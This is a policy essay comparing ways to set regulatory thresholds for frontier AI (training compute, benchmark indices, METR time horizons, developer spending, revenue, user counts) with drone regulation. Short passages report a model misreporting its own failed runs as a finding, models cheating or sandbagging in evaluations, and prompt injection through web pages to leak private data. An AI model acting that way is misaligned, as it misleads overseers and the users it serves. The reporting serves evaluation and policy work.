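New York's original RAISE Act counted any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a frontier model as a frontier model too, however little compute its training used. The final version has no such clause because it follows California's definition. Lawmakers therefore gave up a remedy for one of the best-known weaknesses of compute thresholds for the sake of a uniform standard. The clause was also flawed, since it would have covered tiny distilled models with few of the original model's abilities.

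LawAI replies that how a rule treats distilled models should depend on the rule's purpose. If a rule only requires documents, one set for the teacher is probably enough, and another set for each similar student would be wasteful. Rules meant to prevent a dangerous use must also cover the students to be effective. Under the state laws, officials would at least learn from the documents what the teacher can do, but they would learn much less about a student made by another company, particularly a foreign one.

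### Further training after the main run

Fine-tuning and similar methods can improve a model a great deal with very little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning typically uses about 1% of the compute of the main run, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. If a model's main run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuning at 1% would raise the total to only 2.02 × 10^25, far below the states' threshold, but the finished model may perform like one above the threshold, trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

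Heim and Koessler have two replies. The first is that regulators can allow for this by setting the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten. The second is that the same methods also improve large models, sometimes by more, so a small model rarely overtakes a large one from a later generation. The second reply supports using compute to rank models. It does not help a regulator who is worried about a particular level of ability, because smaller models can still reach that level while the largest models move further ahead.

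Heim and Koessler published those figures shortly before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Developers train models like o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. This can take far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, which weakens their case for counting only the main run. California instead counts the original run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses nearly the same words.

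Counting all the computation used to train a model raises the question of who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. A company that fine-tunes an open model of 1.1 × 10^26 operations for a week ends up with a model above 10^26. California's definition of a frontier developer appears to exclude small firms that do this, because it covers a person only if that person used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. SB 1047 had set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, treating a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

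### Computation during use

Reasoning models also do more computation each time someone uses them, which improves their answers. A threshold for training compute does not count this computation, so a model below the threshold that works on a problem for an hour may do better than a model above it that answers in a second.

LawAI acknowledged in 2025 that a threshold based only on training compute could miss models that rely heavily on inference. It argued that training still matters because, when two models use the same amount of inference compute, the one with more training compute tends to do better. This is a good reason to expect the most dangerous model to have used a lot of training compute, but it doesn't establish how dangerous a model just below the threshold can become when a wealthy user runs it for a long time.

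Transformer suggested counting inference compute as well. That would make compute much less like weight. Training compute is fixed once training ends, as a drone's weight is fixed at takeoff, but inference compute is more like a drone's speed on a particular flight. It depends on the user, can change from one task to the next, and may be unknown when the developer has to decide whether to notify anyone. A law could refer to a model's normal inference compute, but the drone chart shows how much trouble the word "normally" can cause. Counting total use over a model's lifetime would be worse, because a popular chatbot that answers simple questions for hundreds of millions of people can use far more computation than it took to train, even if no single answer is dangerous.

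### Narrow models

Some specialized models, like general-purpose ones, could help someone do great harm. A skilled person might use a model that predicts protein structures or works with genetic sequences to design something dangerous. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that such models generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones.

Biden's order dealt with this by setting a second reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to one estimate, only one model had crossed that threshold by July 2024.

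Lowering the threshold would not clearly solve the problem. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, since scaling laws for specialized biological tools are poorly established and data quality matters much more than for general-purpose models. At Clark's prices, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000. Many university laboratories could afford that, so a threshold at that level would no longer exempt small developers, and it would be a poor guide to which of them had made something dangerous.

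The current state laws leave these models out. California covers only "foundation models", which must be trained on broad data, produce general output and suit a wide range of tasks. The text published by the New York State Senate has the same three conditions, and so does the FRONTIER Act. A model trained only on viral genomes would fail these conditions whether its training took 10^23 or 10^27 operations, so changing the compute threshold would not bring it under these laws. Any rule for such models needs another criterion, such as their training data or their measured capabilities.

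## Measured capability as the counterpart of weight

A regulator could directly test what a model can do, however much compute its training took. The same test of biological knowledge works on distilled models, fine-tuned models and narrow models trained on viral genomes, all of which a compute threshold can miss. Measured capability is closer to the hazard than any other quantity that might satisfy premise 4.

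The FAA's injury standard for flight over people is the drone rule closest to a measured-capability threshold for AI. It requires a manufacturer to show how badly its drone would hurt someone. This tracks injury better than weight does, but it requires a test method that the FAA accepts. AI developers and regulators also need accepted tests, and they agree less about them than drone manufacturers and the FAA do.

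### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability above which a rule or safeguard applies. A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm, in likelihood and severity, above which an activity is unacceptable. For example, the ability to guide a novice through making a known toxin is a capability, and a rise of one in a thousand in the yearly chance of a toxin attack is a risk. Estimating that risk requires knowing the model's capability and also who would attempt an attack, what they could do without the model, and how well hospitals and police would respond.

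Older industries use risk thresholds routinely. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Estimates of AI risk are far less reliable, so Koessler and her co-authors give each kind of threshold a different job:

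| Threshold | What it measures | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | An initial filter for further scrutiny, oversight and precautions such as security |
| Capability | What the model can do | The key trigger for additional safety measures, including fast ones such as a pause |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | The ideal but immature basis for requiring safety measures, either directly or by helping to set capability thresholds |

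Companies do not always distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. In 2023, OpenAI used the term "risk thresholds" for levels it had defined by what a model could do.

To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces the paths by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk becomes too high. Some invented numbers show how hard this is. Suppose a government accepts an extra 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a certain kind of attack, and 20 people a year would seriously attempt one with a model's help. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by about:

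0.001 / 20 = 0.00005

That allowance is 1 in 20,000, far too small a change for any practical experiment to detect. The figure of 20 would-be attackers is also a guess, and if there were 200, the allowance would shrink to 1 in 200,000.

Koessler and colleagues still think the exercise is worthwhile. A company that sets its risk limit in advance can less easily talk itself into accepting whatever risk its finished model poses, although it then has an incentive to produce low estimates. Without any estimates, it may set thresholds for autonomy and persuasion that correspond to very different levels of risk. They recommend that companies use risk estimates to inform capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds.

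Capability therefore remains a proxy for danger, because the danger can change with the number of would-be attackers while the model's test scores stay the same.

### One score from many benchmarks

The simplest counterpart of weight would be a single number for how capable a model is. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of questions and tasks. Epoch estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

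According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. A legal threshold of 165 would therefore have covered only Astra if it used the overall index, but only Fable if lawmakers had cared mainly about hacking and used the software engineering score.

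A model's score can also change when the model does not. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, put Fable 5.1 at 166 on 23 October, two points higher than before, presumably because the group had added or revised results (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That rise would have moved Fable above the imaginary threshold of 165. The newsletter also reported reviews of eight individual benchmarks, which found one sound, three flawed and four without enough information for a verdict.

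Someone also has to choose what goes into an index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe an index of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and biology. They left out government and real estate to cover the fields where the best models matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they considered it bad at software engineering. Their choice of fields suits buyers and investors, but a regulator worried about biological weapons would learn little from an average that includes trading.

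Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on a benchmark may reflect a trivial improvement or a huge one. This is a serious problem for measuring how fast AI is improving, but it matters less for a threshold, which only has to put models in the right order. It becomes a problem again when a regulator wants a safety margin. Points, unlike pounds, vary in size, so nobody can say how much more dangerous a model scoring 165 is than one scoring 160.

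Even the order in which an index ranks models can be wrong for practical purposes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable.

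An earlier round of the test suggests why the two kinds of result differ. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. In one of their tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark that checked only whether the code worked might have given it full marks.

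Epoch AI's test covers only about a dozen tasks from one organization, and Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean a job is 65% automated. Every piece of work at that level would have had to be revised or rejected.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself may need only a few minutes, because the horizon measures the task's difficulty rather than the model's running time.

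The calculation has five steps.

1. METR assembles about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. Skilled people do most of the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people needed 2 and 8 hours, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If nobody finished it, a researcher estimates the length.
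3. The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve, which METR (2026) sets out in a post about its modelling choices, can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. When t equals h, t / h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make its passes and failures most likely.

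Many tasks closely resemble one another, so METR groups them into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Suppose h is 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and β is 0.6. The formula gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. To find the longest task the model completes 80% of the time, solve for t:

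t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β) = 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours

The model's time horizon is 12 hours at a 50% success rate but just over one hour at an 80% success rate. If a law set its threshold at "an eight-hour time horizon" without specifying a success rate, it would be unclear whether the law covered the model.

The method can also produce odd results near the top of its range. A better record can lower a model's measured horizon, whereas adding a battery to a drone always increases its weight. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, a strict improvement on its real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the curve could fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which moved the 50% point toward longer tasks.

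### What recent horizons show

METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year:

2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached up to 27 hours. If horizons grew tenfold a year, they would reach 270 hours by late 2027, or nearly seven working weeks.

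The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size equals about four months of progress. That is accurate enough for a government deciding when to prepare for a new ability, but a company disputing whether its model is over a legal threshold would use the possible error to support its case.

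Equal multiples of task length also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

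The larger doubt is whether results on software tasks apply to other kinds of work. METR's contractors get clear instructions and no background, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. In its guide to the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on some measures, but noted that these were mostly in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in those fields because software can check the answers.

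The November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside AI companies also suggest shorter horizons than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success and found gaps of 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. It used horizons extrapolated from the models' scores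 on Epoch AI's index rather than measured by METR, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. The company figures also depend on which tasks staff give to agents, since staff may keep the easy ones or the hard ones for themselves.

A horizon measured on software tasks could still be useful to a regulator concerned about automated hacking, because hacking resembles METR's tasks and an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt succeeded. It would be a poor guide to whether a model can run a laboratory or manage people.

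### Occasional success and reliable success

METR uses a 50% success rate partly because it is the easiest to measure. An estimate at 99% would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could distort it.

The choice matters because a model that usually succeeds may still be unreliable. If it is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance (0.97^20) of completing 20 tasks without a mistake, but a benchmark that scores each task once would still report 97%.

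For some hazards, the worst performance is what counts. A hospital that relies on a model needs it to be right nearly every time. An attacker may need only one success. If a model writes a working piece of attack code in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is:

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

However, attempts are not fully independent. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so repetition would help only with the rest. The attacker also has to recognize which attempt succeeded, which is easy when the code opens a locked system but much harder when the output is a recipe for a pathogen.

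As with weight, the right measure depends on the hazard. A regulator concerned with accidents might set a minimum 99% horizon that a model should reach before people rely on it unsupervised. A regulator concerned with attacks would want to know the best the model can do in many attempts.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Most developers' thresholds concern particular dangers, not general ability. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy that tied safeguards to abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, which they could define by capability, estimated risk or other means.

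The cheapest tests of dangerous ability are sets of questions, for example about laboratory methods. More realistic tests give a model a long task, such as breaking into a practice network. In biology, the most direct evidence comes from trials that compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial of this kind with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but newer models were already in use when the paper came out in February, and a trial of this size could miss a modest effect.

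Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with non-novel weapons, and the higher one covers help with novel weapons, which could do more damage because nobody has prepared for them. In September 2026 Anthropic published the system card (its report on a model's test results and safeguards) for Claude Opus 5.5, which it treated as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold.

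Anthropic's thresholds describe kinds of help, and no score corresponds to them exactly. Its staff have to judge whether results from different tests together amount to that kind of help. This is more like making a medical diagnosis than reading a scale, and two careful experts could disagree. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

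If Anthropic wrongly treats a model as having reached a threshold, the model refuses some legitimate biologists' questions. The opposite mistake may help people who want a biological weapon. A company can therefore reasonably apply safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model could give such help, without waiting for proof.

Anthropic's newest model also shows the difference between capability and risk. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. Both are the same underlying model with the same capabilities, but the risk depends on the safeguards and on who has access. Likewise, a parachute hardly changes a drone's weight but makes a fall much less dangerous.

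### Testing a model and weighing a drone

Different people weighing the same drone get nearly the same answer, but teams testing the same model may not, because the result depends on the tools they give it, the instructions they write and the amount of computation they allow. METR first tries a new model on a small set of tasks, chooses the software that lets the model use tools, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the full set, about 1,000 attempts in all. Staff check whether the model had enough computation and whether it cheated. The process takes at least a week or two.

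Weighing a drone accurately takes little effort, but a careless test of an AI model is likely to produce a score that is too low. Someone may also find a better way to use the model after its release, so a test establishes only the minimum it can do. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use.

Capability tests come too late for decisions developers must make before training, and forecasts are a poor substitute. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that by early March her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative, because a new model had more than doubled the time horizon of the previous leader, released less than three months earlier.

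Tests can also run out of difficult tasks. The 95% confidence interval for that model, Opus 4.6, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the pace METR reported in November, that range covers about 13 months of progress. None of the tasks at the time was longer than 30 hours, and by May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Excluding publicly available tasks would have cut the model's estimate from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because of a handful of optimization problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

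METR can add harder tasks, but having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work before any model is tested. Each new set may also change the results. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated its figures for 14 of the 33 models it had measured (METR, 2026). The new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error, but some of the other models were no longer available for testing, whereas the Pentagon can still weigh a Raven drone from 2008.

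A saturated test is less of a problem for a low threshold than for a high one. If a model passes nearly every task of up to 16 hours, a regulator can be confident that its horizon exceeds four hours, but cannot tell from the same test whether it is below 100 hours. Saturation will therefore be a problem first for developers who rely on tests to prove that a model is safe, because passing every task does not rule out more dangerous abilities.

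AI developers usually run capability tests on their own models, and they have money at stake in the results. Drone manufacturers also test their own products against the FAA's injury standard, but anyone can buy the drone and repeat the test. An outsider can buy access to a released AI model, but generally not to the version without safeguards or to a model the company uses only internally.

### Outside testers and the choice of models to test

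Independent testing answers part of the objection about self-interest. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped to show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could make the results misleading. METR could not have checked all the answers, but hiding a problem is riskier for a company if it has to lie about it in writing.

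Outside evaluators still need the developer's consent to get access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence but kept the right to redact it. Although METR was free to publish its main conclusions, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions, though METR disclosed which findings depended on the missing evidence. A regulator with legal powers could inspect such evidence without publishing it, as aviation authorities already do with manufacturers' confidential designs.

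Rules can also allow for imprecise test results. A regulator could set the threshold well below the level that worries it, require several different tests, and repeat them when better tools appear. It could also put the burden of proof on the developer, so that an unclear result triggers the safeguard. These measures reduce the chance of missing a dangerous model, but they also restrict more models that are harmless.

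The usual way to limit the cost of testing is to use compute to decide which models must be tested, which keeps the number manageable. A projection cited by Crowell & Moring suggests that there will be about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027. One team that needs a week or two for each could test them all in 30 to 60 weeks. More than 200 models by 2030 would need several teams, and tests of a model's biological ability that involve human volunteers would take much longer.

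But a compute filter loses much of the benefit of testing capability, because nobody would have to test the distilled models and narrow biological models that fall below the threshold, and those are the models for which a capability test would add the most. A regulator could partly fix this by also requiring tests for any model trained largely on biological data, or by testing a sample of smaller models each year. A sample would not catch every dangerous model, but it would show how quickly abilities that first appeared above the threshold were spreading below it.

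## Developer size and number of users as criteria

Training compute and test scores are properties of a model. Some policy writers prefer to measure the developer's spending or revenue, and the EU also considers how many people use a model. These criteria depart from the analogy in premise 4, because a drone's weight is a property of the drone itself. However, drone regulators have also started to consider factors other than the aircraft.

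### The case for regulating the developer

A year after criticizing compute thresholds, Dean Ball proposed an alternative with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend rules that apply to a company because of its size or activity, regardless of any one model's properties. The rules would cover only developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan base their argument on three premises.

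One reason to base thresholds on the developer rather than on individual models is that much of the risk comes from a company's conduct as a whole. Suppose a developer discovers a much better training algorithm and guards it badly. A foreign government could steal the algorithm and build powerful models with it, even if the developer's own models were harmless. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Testing each one separately could miss what they can do together.

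Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law largely regulates banks as institutions, because a bank's internal failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, and the law regulates drugs product by product. The bank comparison suits a company that runs its models on its own computers, where it can change them and must keep defending them against new attacks. It suits open models less well, because a developer that has published a model for anyone to download has about as little control over the copies as a drug company has over pills it has sold.

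The second premise is that models change too quickly to be the legal unit. A developer may fine-tune a model, connect it to new tools or run dozens of copies in parallel, and a law about "new models" has to specify which of these changes creates one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a developer to disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or using. Between those reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add substantially to the risk of severe harm. This would avoid the need to define where one model ends and the next begins, but the developer would initially judge which decisions are major.

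This premise also supports an argument against capability thresholds. If finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. A threshold based on company size doesn't create that incentive.

The third premise is that the most advanced developers are few and easy to identify. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten in the United States in 2025, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They expect this list to change much more slowly than the list of leading models, so legislators without technical training could follow it more easily.

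### A billion dollars of research

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work toward models with broad, roughly human-level abilities counts, so an insurer could spend any amount on claims-processing software without being covered. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine the two.

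A rough calculation shows how this threshold compares with the American states' 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler put the final training run for a model of that size at $70 million. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, estimate that as much as 90% of the true cost of developing a model comes before the final run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. The whole project might then cost:

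$70 million / 0.1 = $700 million

A company that developed one such model a year and did no other research would spend less than $1 billion. The spending threshold is therefore probably the higher of the two, at least for companies with a single large project.

An annual total also avoids some accounting disputes, because nobody has to decide which model a failed experiment belongs to. It leaves others unresolved, such as how to divide the cost of a data center that both trains models and serves customers. A company could also spread its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, anyone who tried this would be easy to notice.

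Another option is a hybrid, in which the law would apply to all of a developer's risky activities once the developer had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP. This would cover stolen algorithms and sabotage by employees, but it would bring back the difficulties of counting compute.

### Small developers with dangerous models

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, instead cautions against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the expert group warned that such thresholds "may inadvertently ignore key players" and thought training compute might be the most attractive option. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agreed "at present", provided that lawmakers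 combined compute with other measures.

The objection is strongest against headcount, since a company of fifty people can spend a billion dollars. It still applies to spending, because equally capable models become much cheaper to train within a few years. Specialized biological models are already so cheap to train that no plausible spending threshold would cover the companies that build them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of this. If dangerous abilities spread to many developers, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They think a second set of entity rules might work if the dangerous systems came from a manageable number of firms, but they doubt that would last. Restricting who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder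 to attack. They maintain that the leading developers would need their own rules even then, because new dangers would probably appear in those developers' systems first. Transformer defended compute thresholds in much the same way, and the same limit applies to this argument.

California's legislators acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

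The opposite error is to cover a large company that builds only harmless models. For example, a firm could spend $1.2 billion on a general-purpose assistant that turns out to be much less capable than free alternatives. How much this error matters depends on the duties imposed on covered companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from public disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo, but they don't choose among them. Disclosure would be a small burden on such a firm, while constant inspection would waste the time of inspectors the government needs elsewhere.

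### Revenue thresholds

Appenzeller and Perault, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that a startup must spend heavily on training before it has anything to sell, so thresholds based on cost or compute put it in the same class as a large company. Revenue comes later, and a company with enough of it can pay for lawyers and auditors.

Appenzeller and Perault also point out that training costs are hard to assign when developers build on one another's work. The Chinese company DeepSeek made one of its models by further training an open model from Meta on text that another DeepSeek model had helped to produce. By their estimates, the final training run probably cost less than $1,000 and the research behind the text cost millions. Including all of the two companies' related research would bring the total closer to $1 billion. A regulator enforcing a $100 million cost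 threshold could defend placing the model above or below it. Revenue avoids this problem because it appears in a company's accounts.

Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the outcome because its funds invest in startups that a high revenue threshold would exempt. The point about assigning costs is still sound, but the suggested thresholds deserve more suspicion. Appenzeller and Perault mention $550 billion, from a congressional bill about dominant online platforms, and $100 billion, from a Texas proposal. When they wrote, even the lower figure would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, which were much larger than the companies they wanted to protect.

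Critics complain that cost and compute thresholds mistake "input proxies" for the harms that regulation is meant to prevent. Revenue is no closer to those harms than cost or compute, since a company with no customers can still train a dangerous model, use it internally or have it stolen. Revenue does indicate who can afford to comply, which is reasonable to consider when setting duties.

### How California and the EU combine the criteria

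California's SB 53 uses a revenue threshold alongside a compute threshold. A company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid the revenue threshold by splitting itself up. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the law's obligations apply only to large frontier developers.

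The statute's revenue test is meant to reflect a developer's resources. The law directs a state agency to recommend updates so that the definition continues to cover "well-resourced frontier developers", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The California Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) lists an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

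The test counts all revenue, from AI or anything else, so a carmaker that trained one model above the compute threshold would be a large developer. A startup that had raised $2 billion from investors but had few customers would not be, even if its model were much more capable. It would still have to disclose some safety information and report incidents.

The EU's AI Act uses the number of users, but not revenue, to help decide which models pose systemic risk. Under Annex XIII, the European Commission can consider how many registered users a model has, among other criteria, when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption covers only the model's reach, so the Commission must still judge whether the model poses a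 systemic risk.

California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold, so the revenue test narrows the group. The EU's stricter rules can apply to a model through either high compute or a designation based partly on its number of users, so designation widens the group. A popular model trained with little compute could therefore come under the EU's stricter rules, but its developer's revenue alone would not trigger California's heaviest duties.

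### What the number of users measures

A simple formula separates the number of people a failure reaches from how badly it hurts them:

expected harm = N × p × s

The harm an AI system could cause depends on how many people use it, how likely a failure is to harm each of them, and how severe that harm is on average. Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot and a flaw gives 1 in 100,000 of them, or 3,000 people, harmful medical advice. A tool for designing viruses might have only 200 users, but one of them could start an epidemic that kills people who never used the tool. A threshold based on the number of users would put the chatbot far above the virus tool because it ignores severity.

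The number of users is still worth knowing. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on. An attacker might hide instructions in web pages to trick it into revealing private information, or plant malicious text in its training data. A worn-out motor brings down only one drone, but such an attack can do great damage even if the model isn't capable of anything catastrophic, because everyone who uses it shares the same weakness.

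Users are hard to count. A bank may register as one business user and then use the model on a million customers' loan applications. People can run an open model on their own computers without registering.

### Fleet size and population density in Part 108

Population density has the same role in a drone's ground risk as the number of users in the formula. It affects how likely a falling drone is to hit someone, but not how badly the impact injures them. The FAA's proposed Part 108 rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight would use density, weight, and the size of the operator's fleet. Most commercial operators currently need an individual waiver for such flights.

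Part 108 is not yet final. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025 and sent a final version to the White House for review in July 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still there on 3 December 2026, four days before Congress's deadline.

The proposal would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds, including whatever they carry. That is also where the Pentagon's Group 3 ends. Smaller operations would need only a permit, with limits that depend on the type of work. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) gives these among others:

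| Work under a permit | Maximum weight | Maximum active drones | Highest density category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 lb | 100 | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 lb | 25 | 3 |
| Agriculture | 1,320 lb | 10 | 1 |

The density categories run from 1, for remote areas, to 5, for the centers of major cities. Category 3 includes suburbs. Operators who want to exceed the permit limits would generally need a certificate, which involves a closer review and more FAA oversight. With a certificate, a delivery company could fly drones of up to 110 pounds over areas of any density, according to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive.

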